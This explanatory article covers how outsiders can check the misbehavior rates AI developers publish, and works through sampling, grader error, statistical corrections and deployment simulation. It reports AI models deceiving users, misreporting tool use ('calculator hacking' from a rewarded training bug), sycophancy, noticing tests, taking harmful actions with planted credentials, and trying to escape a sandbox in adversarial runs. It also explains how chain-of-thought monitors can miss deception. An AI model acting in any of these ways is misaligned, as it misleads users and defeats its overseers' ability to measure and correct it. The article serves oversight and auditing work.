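# How outsiders can check the misbehavior rates that AI developers report

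## What developers report about misbehavior in real use

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, publish figures on how often their models misbehave in real use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has reported the share of replies in which a model deceived its user. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has reported the share of conversations in which Claude risked leading someone into false beliefs. Each figure is a misbehavior rate, meaning the share of a stated unit (replies, conversations, users or agent runs) in which a model did something its developer classes as undesired. An agent run is a task that a model carries out over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

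A developer can cite a falling misbehavior rate as evidence that its new model is safer than the last one. Outsiders have little evidence to check this claim against, because the rate comes from private conversations and agent logs that only the developer holds. Possible checks include re-measuring with public data, legal disclosure, and cryptographic proof, and they differ greatly in which claims they can test.

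### Three kinds of claim

The simplest claim is a rate in production traffic, meaning the conversations and agent runs of real users rather than tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it compared the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, with an older reasoning model, o3. Both models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which outsiders usually cannot see. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over the chains of thought from a large set of conversations that it describes as representative of production traffic. The monitor looked for replies that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, such as a claim to have finished a task that it never finished. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's tests and known faults at release, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of replies from o3 and about 2.1% of replies from a near-final gpt-5-thinking.

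Some figures about users can be mistaken for misbehavior rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people active on ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is a figure about users, not the model. It also reports that after an update, replies that fell short of the company's own standard became 65% to 80% less common across several mental-health areas. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so a 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

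In aggregated usage analysis, software reads the conversations and researchers see only counts and summaries. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Who's in Charge?* to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. A small Claude model first removed conversations that were very unlikely to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for such distortion in the rest from none to severe. Severe potential to distort beliefs, which includes cases where Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. Anthropic put the severe rate at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

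Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for harm, meaning whether a conversation could lead someone astray, because a transcript rarely shows what the person went on to believe or do. They found signs that the conversation had actually distorted the user's beliefs in 0.048% of cases. They regard their estimates of actual distortion as a likely lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it so. The ratings reflect the user's conduct as well as the model's. For example, a conversation counts as severe on value judgments when the user systematically hands moral judgment over to the chatbot. They calculate that, at 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

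Finally, a count of incidents does not show how often they occur. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, included six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, citing unnamed sources. Both numbers can be right, because Mills's total mixes internal tests with real use and failed attempts with successful ones, while OpenAI wrote up six cases. Turning either count into a frequency would require a rule for what qualifies as an incident and the total number of runs.

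### Rates from constructed tests

Developers also publish misbehavior rates from tests they design themselves, which are easy to confuse with usage rates. Mills reports one beside the incident total, stating that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, the sealed environment used for testing, in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without escaping. A Russian news report, *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), adds that the runs lacked the usual safeguards and that the 1.5% includes attempts to change the sandbox's settings. Anthropic rated every case as low in severity: the model crossed a weak barrier, altered nothing, stopped and reported what it had done. In another simulation, testers gave the model credentials that appeared to give access to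 a public software registry, and it took potentially harmful actions in about half of the runs. Neither rate estimates how often the model does such things for customers.

Results for o3 and gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI monitored in production, show how much the measured rate of misbehavior depends on the setting. OpenAI also gave both models tasks with something missing or broken and measured how often they covered this up. The evaluation organization Apollo Research put them in a scenario where the instructions set a goal, and recorded whether they reported a false value. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* includes results with and without an extra sentence or so urging the model to pursue that goal strongly.

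| Setting | Source | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations representative of production | OpenAI | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | OpenAI | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | OpenAI | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | OpenAI | 87% | 9% |
| False value reported, ordinary goal | Apollo Research | 0% | 3% |
| False value reported, strongly urged goal | Apollo Research | 1% | 21% |

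In production, the monitor flagged o3 a little over twice as often as GPT-5. When the image was missing, the ratio was nearly ten to one. In Apollo Research's scenario, however, GPT-5 was less honest than o3. Apollo notes that o3 was more deceptive on other evaluations, so the reversal is specific to this scenario.

OpenAI warns against treating misbehavior rates in tests as rates in real use. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it explains that it built one test set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". For GPT-5.5, OpenAI separately estimated rates on a production-like sample of user traffic, after removing identifying details.

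Tests remain necessary because some failures are too rare to study reliably in ordinary use. OpenAI says it tests its models on especially difficult mental-health conversations because real ones are so uncommon that small changes in method can shift the estimate considerably. But a model may notice that it is being tested. In the registry simulation, Opus 5.5 suspected a test in about a third of cases. Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that evidence from real conversations is less vulnerable to this problem, but they concede that outside evaluators generally cannot get that evidence.

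### What the developer stores, and why it stays closed

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the developer's servers pass it to the model along with the earlier turns of the conversation and a set of standing instructions. The model may write a chain of thought and call tools such as a search engine before it replies, and the developer can store all of this. Raw logs are the stored text of prompts, replies, tool calls and reasoning, before any summary or aggregation. Agents produce far more of this text than chats do, since a single run can involve a long series of tool calls. When OpenAI's review of its incidents dragged on, its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the company was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs", Asianet Newsable reported.

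Developers do not keep all their data indefinitely, so an outsider who checks a rate a year after it was published may find that part of the evidence no longer exists. Anthropic, for example, retains Claude.ai conversations for only a limited period. To follow disempowerment over a full year, its researchers had to use conversations that users had submitted by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and these users may differ from others.

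Researchers inside the companies also have limited access to user conversations. Anthropic designed its disempowerment study so that researchers could examine patterns without seeing a specific person's conversation. Sheahan and Carroll worked with de-identified production data and published only aggregate rates and statistical comparisons.

Privacy is the most obvious reason for this. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and suicidal thoughts, and the details can identify them even after software has removed the names. Business customers also send source code and their own clients' records through the developer's programming interface (API), often under contracts that restrict what the developer may do with the material. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that Clio, the tool behind Anthropic's study, covers people who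 use the company's app but not businesses that use the API. Models may behave differently in this unmeasured traffic, because an app often has safeguards that are missing when another company builds on the same model.

Logs also contain trade secrets. A competitor could learn from raw chains of thought how a model solves problems, or use them to train an imitation. Releasing logs can also create a security risk, because the log of an agent that broke into another company's systems can contain working attack steps and stolen passwords. Strauss and colleagues add that disclosure may expose a developer to legal liability. When a developer refuses to share logs, an outsider usually cannot tell which of these reasons explains the refusal.

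### Who wants to check, and what the developer wants

Outsiders differ in what they can access. Academics can experiment on the public version of a model, but they have no user logs. Specialist evaluators such as Apollo Research may get to test a model before release, on terms the developer sets. Auditors examine the records a client opens to them, and regulators can demand documents where a statute allows it. Journalists depend on people who talk to them, as Mills did. Strauss and colleagues judge it "nearly impossible" for academics to verify safety claims independently while only developers hold the user logs, incident reports and internal metrics.

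Developers have their own reasons to measure misbehavior accurately. One reason is that they often train on what they measure. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and used the scores as a reward signal in training, so inaccurate scores would have made the model worse. The company had already had to roll back a version of GPT-4o for sycophancy. If a developer misjudges such a fault, it finds out from angry customers or a lawsuit.

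Strauss and colleagues argue that those in the best position to monitor commercial risks have economic and reputational incentives to underplay them. A developer can report favorable results without publishing a false number, by choosing which measurements to publish, for which period and against which baseline. In the mental-health announcement, OpenAI compared production behavior with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. Both comparisons are legitimate, but readers see only the ones that OpenAI selected.

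Some published findings are unflattering, however. Anthropic reported that moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose in its feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, and that users gave such conversations more thumbs-up than average. Its decision to publish both findings suggests that it was not concerned only with looking good.

### Four questions for any reported figure

"Is the number true?" is too coarse a question, because a figure can be right in one respect and misleading in another. It helps to split it into four:

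1. Did the developer compute the figure correctly?
2. Did it use complete data?
3. Are the definition of misbehavior and the grader sound? (A grader is the model or person that labels each sampled reply as misbehavior or not, by a written rule.)
4. Does the figure support the safety conclusion that the developer draws from it?

To check the calculation behind the reported drop from 4.8% to 2.1%, an outsider would recount the monitor's labels and confirm which model wrote each reply. The model matters because the lower figure comes from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. To check completeness, an outsider would need to know how the sample was selected. OpenAI calls the conversations representative, but a reader cannot see whether it left out business traffic, certain languages or conversations that users had deleted. If it did, the rate could be wrong even though the arithmetic was right.

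The published rates also depend on how misbehavior is defined and who or what grades it. OpenAI estimated on an internal dataset that 81% of the replies its monitor flagged were truly deceptive and that the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones, so its rates count some honest replies and miss some deceptive ones. The definition is also broad. In the one category where gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3, the model left out citations that its instructions required, and in many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite. Definitions are even more open to dispute in mental health, where OpenAI reports that clinicians rating the same replies as desirable or undesirable agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The grader is also often the developer's own model, as when Claude Opus 4.5 rated conversations with Claude.

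OpenAI took the drop as validation of its measures against deception. Even if both rates are exactly right, that conclusion depends on the two models having faced similar requests, and people may bring harder or easier tasks to a newer model. The average can also fall while the worst cases become more common, because a missing citation and a fabricated medical result each count as one deceptive reply. A claim that GPT-5 is safe to leave alone with a company's servers would need evidence from agent runs of that kind. Anyone can raise these objections from the published document, but checking the calculation or the completeness of the data requires access to the raw logs, or some proof that stands in for it.

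## How a misbehavior rate is calculated and where errors enter

To produce a misbehavior rate, a developer chooses which traffic to study, draws a sample, and runs a grader over it. The developer then divides the number of flagged cases by the number examined and reports the result. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes these steps for four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Each step can push the rate up or down, and when misbehavior is rare, even a grader with a low error rate can produce more false flags than there are real cases.

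### Choosing the traffic and drawing the sample

Every exclusion narrows what the rate covers. Williams and colleagues left out business and API traffic, among other kinds, and they note that their rates best represent the traffic that remained. Suppose a developer measures 35 cases per 100,000 replies in its consumer app but leaves out business traffic, which makes up 30% of all replies and where misbehavior is five times as common. The rate over all traffic would then be 77 per 100,000, more than twice the measured rate. To judge this risk, an outsider needs a list of the exclusions and the share of total traffic that each one removed.

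Exclusions can also happen later, during the analysis. Sharma and colleagues used a screening model to discard irrelevant conversations and those in which the user showed malicious intent. They excluded the second group because they hold that Claude should not empower such users. These conversations stayed in the total of 1.5 million but could not count as cases.

A misbehavior rate also depends on the dates it covers. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in rates was larger from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation may reflect updates that OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. A developer that sees the data before choosing which week to report can therefore pick a flattering rate. For GPT-5.4, the researchers avoided this choice by registering the measurement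 window in advance, from 7 to 21 days after release.

The sampling method has to match the unit of the rate. For their simulations, Williams and colleagues drew user messages uniformly from recent conversations, so a long conversation was more likely to enter the sample than a short one. Picking one reply from each conversation would give every conversation equal weight. Suppose half of all conversations have 2 replies and half have 38, and misbehavior occurs only in the long ones, at 100 per 100,000 replies. Sampling by reply gives a rate of 95 per 100,000, while sampling one reply per conversation gives 50. An outsider can spot a mismatch if the developer publishes its sampling rule. Ruling out a hand-picked sample is harder because it requires drawing a new sample from the logs.

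### How grader errors change the rate

Developers use a language model to grade replies because hundreds of thousands are too many to read by hand. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to label only the last reply in each conversation, with separate instructions for each of 20 categories of misbehavior.

Two figures describe how well a grader works. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true misbehavior that it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate of misbehavior is p, the expected rate of flags, q, is

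q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term is the misbehavior that the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. Take a true rate of 20 per 100,000 replies, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.9995:

| Per 100,000 replies | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior (20) | 18 | 2 |
| Acceptable (99,980) | 50 | 99,930 |

The grader flags about 68 replies, more than three times the true number of unacceptable ones, and only about 26% of those flags are correct. This happens even though the grader wrongly flags only one in 2,000 acceptable replies, because acceptable replies outnumber unacceptable ones by 5,000 to one.

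In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in real conversations. They audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians who could not see the grader's labels read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm in six. The grader flagged all six and correctly left 589 of the other 594 unflagged, a specificity of 99.2%. Even so, 5 of its 11 flags were false alarms.

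*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates how often a behavior occurs when the behavior is rare and understates it when the behavior is common. The grader in the example overstates the rate when the true rate is below about 0.5%. Above that, it understates the rate because the cases it misses outnumber its false alarms.

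If sensitivity and specificity are known, solving the equation for p recovers the true rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. With 68 flags per 100,000, it gives the true rate of 20. The result depends heavily on the specificity used. If the developer believes specificity is 0.9997, the same 68 flags give a corrected rate of 42 per 100,000. At 0.9993, the result falls below zero, because false alarms alone would produce more flags than the grader raised. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to find similar points in different peer reviews, sets the estimate to zero in such cases.

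Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of human labeling. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of a corrected rate, which accounts for both the graded sample and the human-labeled examples used to test the grader. If a developer grades a million replies and tests the grader on 100 misbehaving and 10,000 acceptable ones, the estimate in the example above is 20 per 100,000, plus or minus roughly 50. Grading more replies would barely reduce this uncertainty, because almost all of it comes from the measurement of specificity.

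### Comparing two models with one grader

A developer that compares two models usually runs the same grader on both. The comparison is fair only if the grader makes errors at the same rate on each model's replies, an assumption that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance.

OpenAI reported that deception fell from 4.8% of replies for o3 to 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking. It estimated that 81% of its monitor's flags were correct and that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive replies. If both estimates held for o3, that model's true rate would be about 4.6%, and the monitor would have wrongly flagged about 1% of honest replies. If the monitor behaved the same way on gpt-5-thinking, only about 55% of its flags there would be correct, because it would wrongly flag honest replies at the same rate while deceptive replies were rarer. The newer model's true rate would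 then be about 1.4%, so the improvement would be greater than OpenAI reported.

The error could also favor the developer. If the newer model deceived in ways that the monitor recognized only half the time, its true rate would be about 2.3%. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs the monitor's sensitivity and specificity for each model.

A misbehavior rate cannot be reliably corrected for missed cases when the grader misses nearly all of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated grader for agents that handle transactions in production. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it flagged nothing. Scaling up zero flags still gives zero, so a near-zero rate from such a grader gives almost no information about the true rate.

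### Looking for the cases a grader missed

The easiest way to audit a grader is to re-read the replies it flagged. This tests for false alarms but not for misses, because the misses are among the unflagged replies. In the worked example, a reviewer who re-reads all 68 flagged replies finds 18 real cases. The reviewer would find the same 18 if the true rate were 36 per 100,000 and the grader caught only half of the real cases.

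Reading a random sample of unflagged replies would distinguish the two situations, but only if the sample were very large. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000 and the grader catches 90% of cases, about 2 in 100,000 unflagged replies are misses. A random sample of 10,000 would then contain 0.2 misses on average, and four times out of five it would contain none. If the true rate is 36 per 100,000 and the grader catches only half of cases, the same sample would contain 1.8 misses on average, but about one time in six it would still contain none.

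By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no events is about 5%. Finding no misses in 10,000 unflagged replies is therefore consistent with up to 30 misses per 100,000, more than the entire true rate in the first case. Stamatis and colleagues applied the rule to their 600 conversations. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six that showed suicidal thinking or self-harm, so they put the upper bound on failures at 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. That bound is low mainly because 594 of the conversations called for no crisis response. Based on only the six that did, the usual 95% interval for Ash's failure rate in such conversations extends up to 46%.

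Stratified sampling makes better use of an auditor's reading time. The auditor divides the replies into groups by how suspicious they look and reads a larger share of the suspicious ones. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor multiplies the misbehavior rate found in each group by that group's share of the traffic, then adds the results.

Suppose the developer has 10 million replies, including about 200 misses, which are cases of misbehavior that the first grader failed to flag. A second, more lenient grader marks 100,000 of the unflagged replies as suspicious, and these include 180 of the misses. An auditor who reads a random 5,000 of the suspicious replies can expect to find 9 misses. Because the auditor read one in 20 of the suspicious replies, multiplying 9 by 20 gives the correct total of 180 for that group. A random sample of 10,000 from all the unflagged replies would probably contain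 no misses.

A sample that deliberately includes many risky-looking cases can badly overstate the error rate unless it is reweighted. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used such a sample to study English translations of Pali texts. The researchers graded 3,000 passages and found major errors in 6.9% of them. The rate was 28% among the 500 riskiest passages and no higher than 4.6% in any other group. Weighting each group by its size in the full collection lowered the estimate to 2.9%.

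The method is weakest at finding misses among replies that look safe. If the auditor also reads 5,000 replies from the remaining 9.9 million and finds no misses, there could still be up to 60 per 100,000 in that group, by the rule of three. Stratification helps only with misses that look suspicious to some grader, human or automated. If a model deceives in a way no grader recognizes, the misses would fall in the group that auditors sample most thinly.

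Screening adds misses because the main grader never receives the conversations that the screener discards. Sharma and colleagues found that their screener discarded about 12% of the conversations that the main grader would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. A grader that would catch 90% of cases on its own would catch only about 79% after such screening. They measured this on conversations that users had rated, and the screener discarded 78% of them. It discarded 93% of the main sample, so its miss rate there may have been different.

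### Behavior too rare to find

Some misbehavior is too rare to appear in the sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that deployed models handle far more requests than testers can examine, and studies ways to generate examples of a rare behavior more often than it occurs naturally. These examples show what a failure looks like, but testers again need weights to calculate a rate from them.

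Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior would have to be for their audit of GPT-5.4 to almost certainly detect it. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled items. The threshold was about 2.9 per 100,000 items. A kind that common should appear about 20 times in the sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

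The audit found nothing new. How reassuring that is depends on whether the audit really detects everything that appears ten times. The researchers have one supporting case, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. They showed that the audit would have caught this behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, but they describe it as relatively common.

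### How well graders agree with experts

All these calculations treat human labels as correct. Whether that is reasonable depends on what people are labeling, and the evidence so far that it is reasonable is strongest for narrow yes-or-no questions.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) adapted clinical case descriptions into 16 messages from people with psychosis and collected replies from four models. Two people judged each reply on seven criteria developed with clinicians, such as whether it validated the user's delusion. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the two people was 0.80. After they settled their differences, three model graders scored 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against the resulting labels.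 A majority vote of the three graders scored 0.74, no better than the best grader alone.

Experts agree far less when they rate overall quality. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists followed the same instructions to rate 360 mental-health replies on eight factors. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, the topics where errors matter most. Some raters were also consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so averaging more ratings would not produce a neutral answer. If a developer tests a grader against labels like these, the grader's measured sensitivity depends on which psychiatrist provided them.

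Percentage agreement can be misleading when misbehavior is rare. The grader that Stamatis and colleagues tested matched the clinicians on 595 of 600 conversations, or 99%. A grader that never flagged anything would have matched them on 594. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, comes to about 0.70. That is still good but less impressive.

Measured agreement between a model and human labelers also depends on the mix of cases in the test set. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) had a model label whether chatbots had completed the user's task in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two of the researchers then labeled 300 of the conversations, 100 for each of the model's three possible answers. The first agreed with the model 52% of the time and the second 39%, while they agreed with each other 62% of the time. After they reweighted the sample to match the full collection,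 the first researcher's estimated agreement with the model rose to 72% and the second's to 81%. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) avoids reporting accuracy on such a sample because it "would mostly reflect our sampling choices".

In Anthropic's disempowerment study, one person rated 50 conversations, drawn from a set that overrepresented severe cases, on seven scales. Sharma and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 matched that person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is little help in judging the study's headline rates, which count only severe cases, because mistaking a moderate case for a severe one is an error of one level.

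### Counting, dividing and reporting

Mistakes can also happen in counting. Williams and colleagues found that they had copied one of their registered rates wrongly, entering 74 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 when the measured rate was 267.7. The error had made their forecasting method look better, and they corrected it. An outsider with the grader's labels could catch this kind of error by recounting them. Adding up categories can also count the same reply more than once, since a reply can belong to several. OpenAI notes this overlap in its mental-health figures, where a single message can show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance.

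Even when every figure is correct, the choice of denominator can change how common a misbehavior appears more than any of these mistakes. In two batches totaling 20,000 Ash conversations, Stamatis and colleagues found three in which a user showed signs of self-harm and the chatbot offered no crisis resources. Those three are 0.015% of all conversations, 0.38% of the 800 that the grader flagged, and 3.75% of the 80 in which clinicians confirmed a risk that a separate safety classifier had missed.

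Misbehavior rates look smallest when they are calculated per reply. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured calculator hacking in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. If cases are independent, a user who receives 500 replies has a 1 − (1 − 0.00035)^500, or about 16%, chance of encountering at least one. Cases probably are not independent, because only some people ask for the kind of calculation that triggers the behavior. If all the cases occurred among a tenth of users, about 8% of all users would encounter at least one, including most of that tenth. A developer can show how many users are affected by publishing the rate per user alongside the rate per reply. OpenAI did this for signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, which it estimated were present in 0.03% of messages but among 0.15% of weekly users.

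A rate also needs an interval to show how far off it could be by chance. Williams and colleagues report that replies giving unsafe help with self-harm fell from 5.0 per 100,000 under GPT-5.2 to 3.7 under GPT-5.4. If each sampled conversation contributed one reply, these rates correspond to about 10 cases in 200,000 and 26 in 700,000. The 95% intervals are then about 2.4 to 9.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 2.4 to 5.4 for GPT-5.4, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

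Most published intervals cover only this kind of chance. Sharma and colleagues give an interval of 0.045% to 0.052% for conversations that actually distorted the user's beliefs. The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it leaves out grader error, and they had only a handful of confirmed examples to test the grader on. They argue that a grader prone to false alarms would have made many obvious mistakes when they searched a larger dataset for examples. Yet false alarms in 1 of every 4,000 conversations would account for about half of the reported rate.

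### What a developer must publish

For outsiders to check a rate at all, the developer has to publish at least six things:

1. The unit, such as replies or conversations, with the average number of replies per conversation and per user so that readers can convert one rate into another.
2. The exclusions, including anything a screener removed, with the share of total traffic that each one took out.
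3. The sample size, with the number of flagged cases, the dates and the sampling rule.
4. The full grader instructions and the name of the grading model. Sharma and colleagues published theirs in full. Williams and colleagues give a one-line description of each category, which leaves borderline cases open.
5. The grader's measured sensitivity and specificity on the model in question, with the number of human-labeled examples behind each figure and how often the human labelers agreed.
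6. An interval that includes the uncertainty about the grader as well as the chance involved in sampling.

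## Estimating the rate from public conversations

An outsider without access to a developer's logs can still send requests to its model and grade the replies, but the resulting rate means little unless the requests resemble what real users ask. OpenAI's researchers have tested a method called deployment simulation, which gets realistic requests by replaying old conversations. They ran it on ChatGPT's private traffic and then on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They could compare both results with rates measured in production, which indicates how close an outsider might get with public data alone.

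### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 and wants to know how often the new model will lie about its tools. Williams and colleagues would make the forecast in five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
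3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before, and add any that turn up to the list of categories.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each category and count the replies it flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on GPT-5.4's real traffic and compare the two rates.

The simulation generates only the last reply in each conversation, so it cannot show how the user would have responded or how a problem might grow over several turns. The researchers simulated more turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

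Unlike constructed tests, replayed real conversations contain easy and difficult requests in their natural proportions, and they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The figure was at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests. Some clues remain, however. A reply in a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues notes that models tend to mention testing when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, both in real use and in simulation.

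The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and API traffic, Temporary Chats, the coding agent Codex, conversations with file attachments, and conversations from OpenAI staff or from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. These exclusions remove many of the settings where a model could do the most damage, such as a coding agent working on a company's files.

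Eleven of the 20 categories they tracked cover content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly cover misconduct by the model, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished work it had not done.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in a public registry on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so the revised forecasts were still blind to the outcome. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

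The simulation did best at predicting whether a type of misbehavior would become more or less common. Across the three releases, the real rate of some type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. The baseline, a set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7. Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the baseline predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the baseline in 16.

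The researchers measured a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so an error of 2× means the forecast was either twice the real rate or half of it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error of 1.5×. At that error, the forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be either 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

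The simulation also had to compete with a much cheaper forecast, which simply assumes that each misbehavior will be as common as it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would conventionally count as evidence of a gain). A few categories illustrate why:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
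|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools roughly tripled. The simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly, while a forecast of no change would have missed the rise. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they became more common. Its errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its gains elsewhere.

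Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5×, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about. But nobody can identify these categories before release, and selecting them afterward guarantees that the no-change assumption was wrong in all of them. OpenAI made only the original March forecasts before release, and these did not significantly outperform either the no-change assumption (p = 0.64) or rates estimated from the challenging prompts (p = 0.13).

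The final forecasts estimated rates more accurately than the challenging prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the baseline stronger.

### Calculator hacking

The method's best supporting evidence and its worst failure both involve calculator hacking, in which a model passes off browser arithmetic as a web search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forum user Jayjader quotes an earlier OpenAI post that attributes it to a training bug, which rewarded superficial use of the web tool. According to the post, calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior after release.

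Calculator hacking appeared when GPT-5.1 answered replayed GPT-5 conversations from before the problem existed. Ordinary requests for calculations were enough to trigger it, so a developer can find a new fault it did not anticipate by replaying old conversations. However, OpenAI did this analysis in retrospect, and calculator hacking is the only new fault it knows of from that period.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, falling to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and roughly triple the rate under GPT-5.2.

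An error like this could occur because users started asking for different things or because the simulated environment differed from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own production conversations with GPT-5.4. The requests now matched, so any remaining gap had to come mainly from the environment. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5×. They suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT users, which they say they have since fixed.

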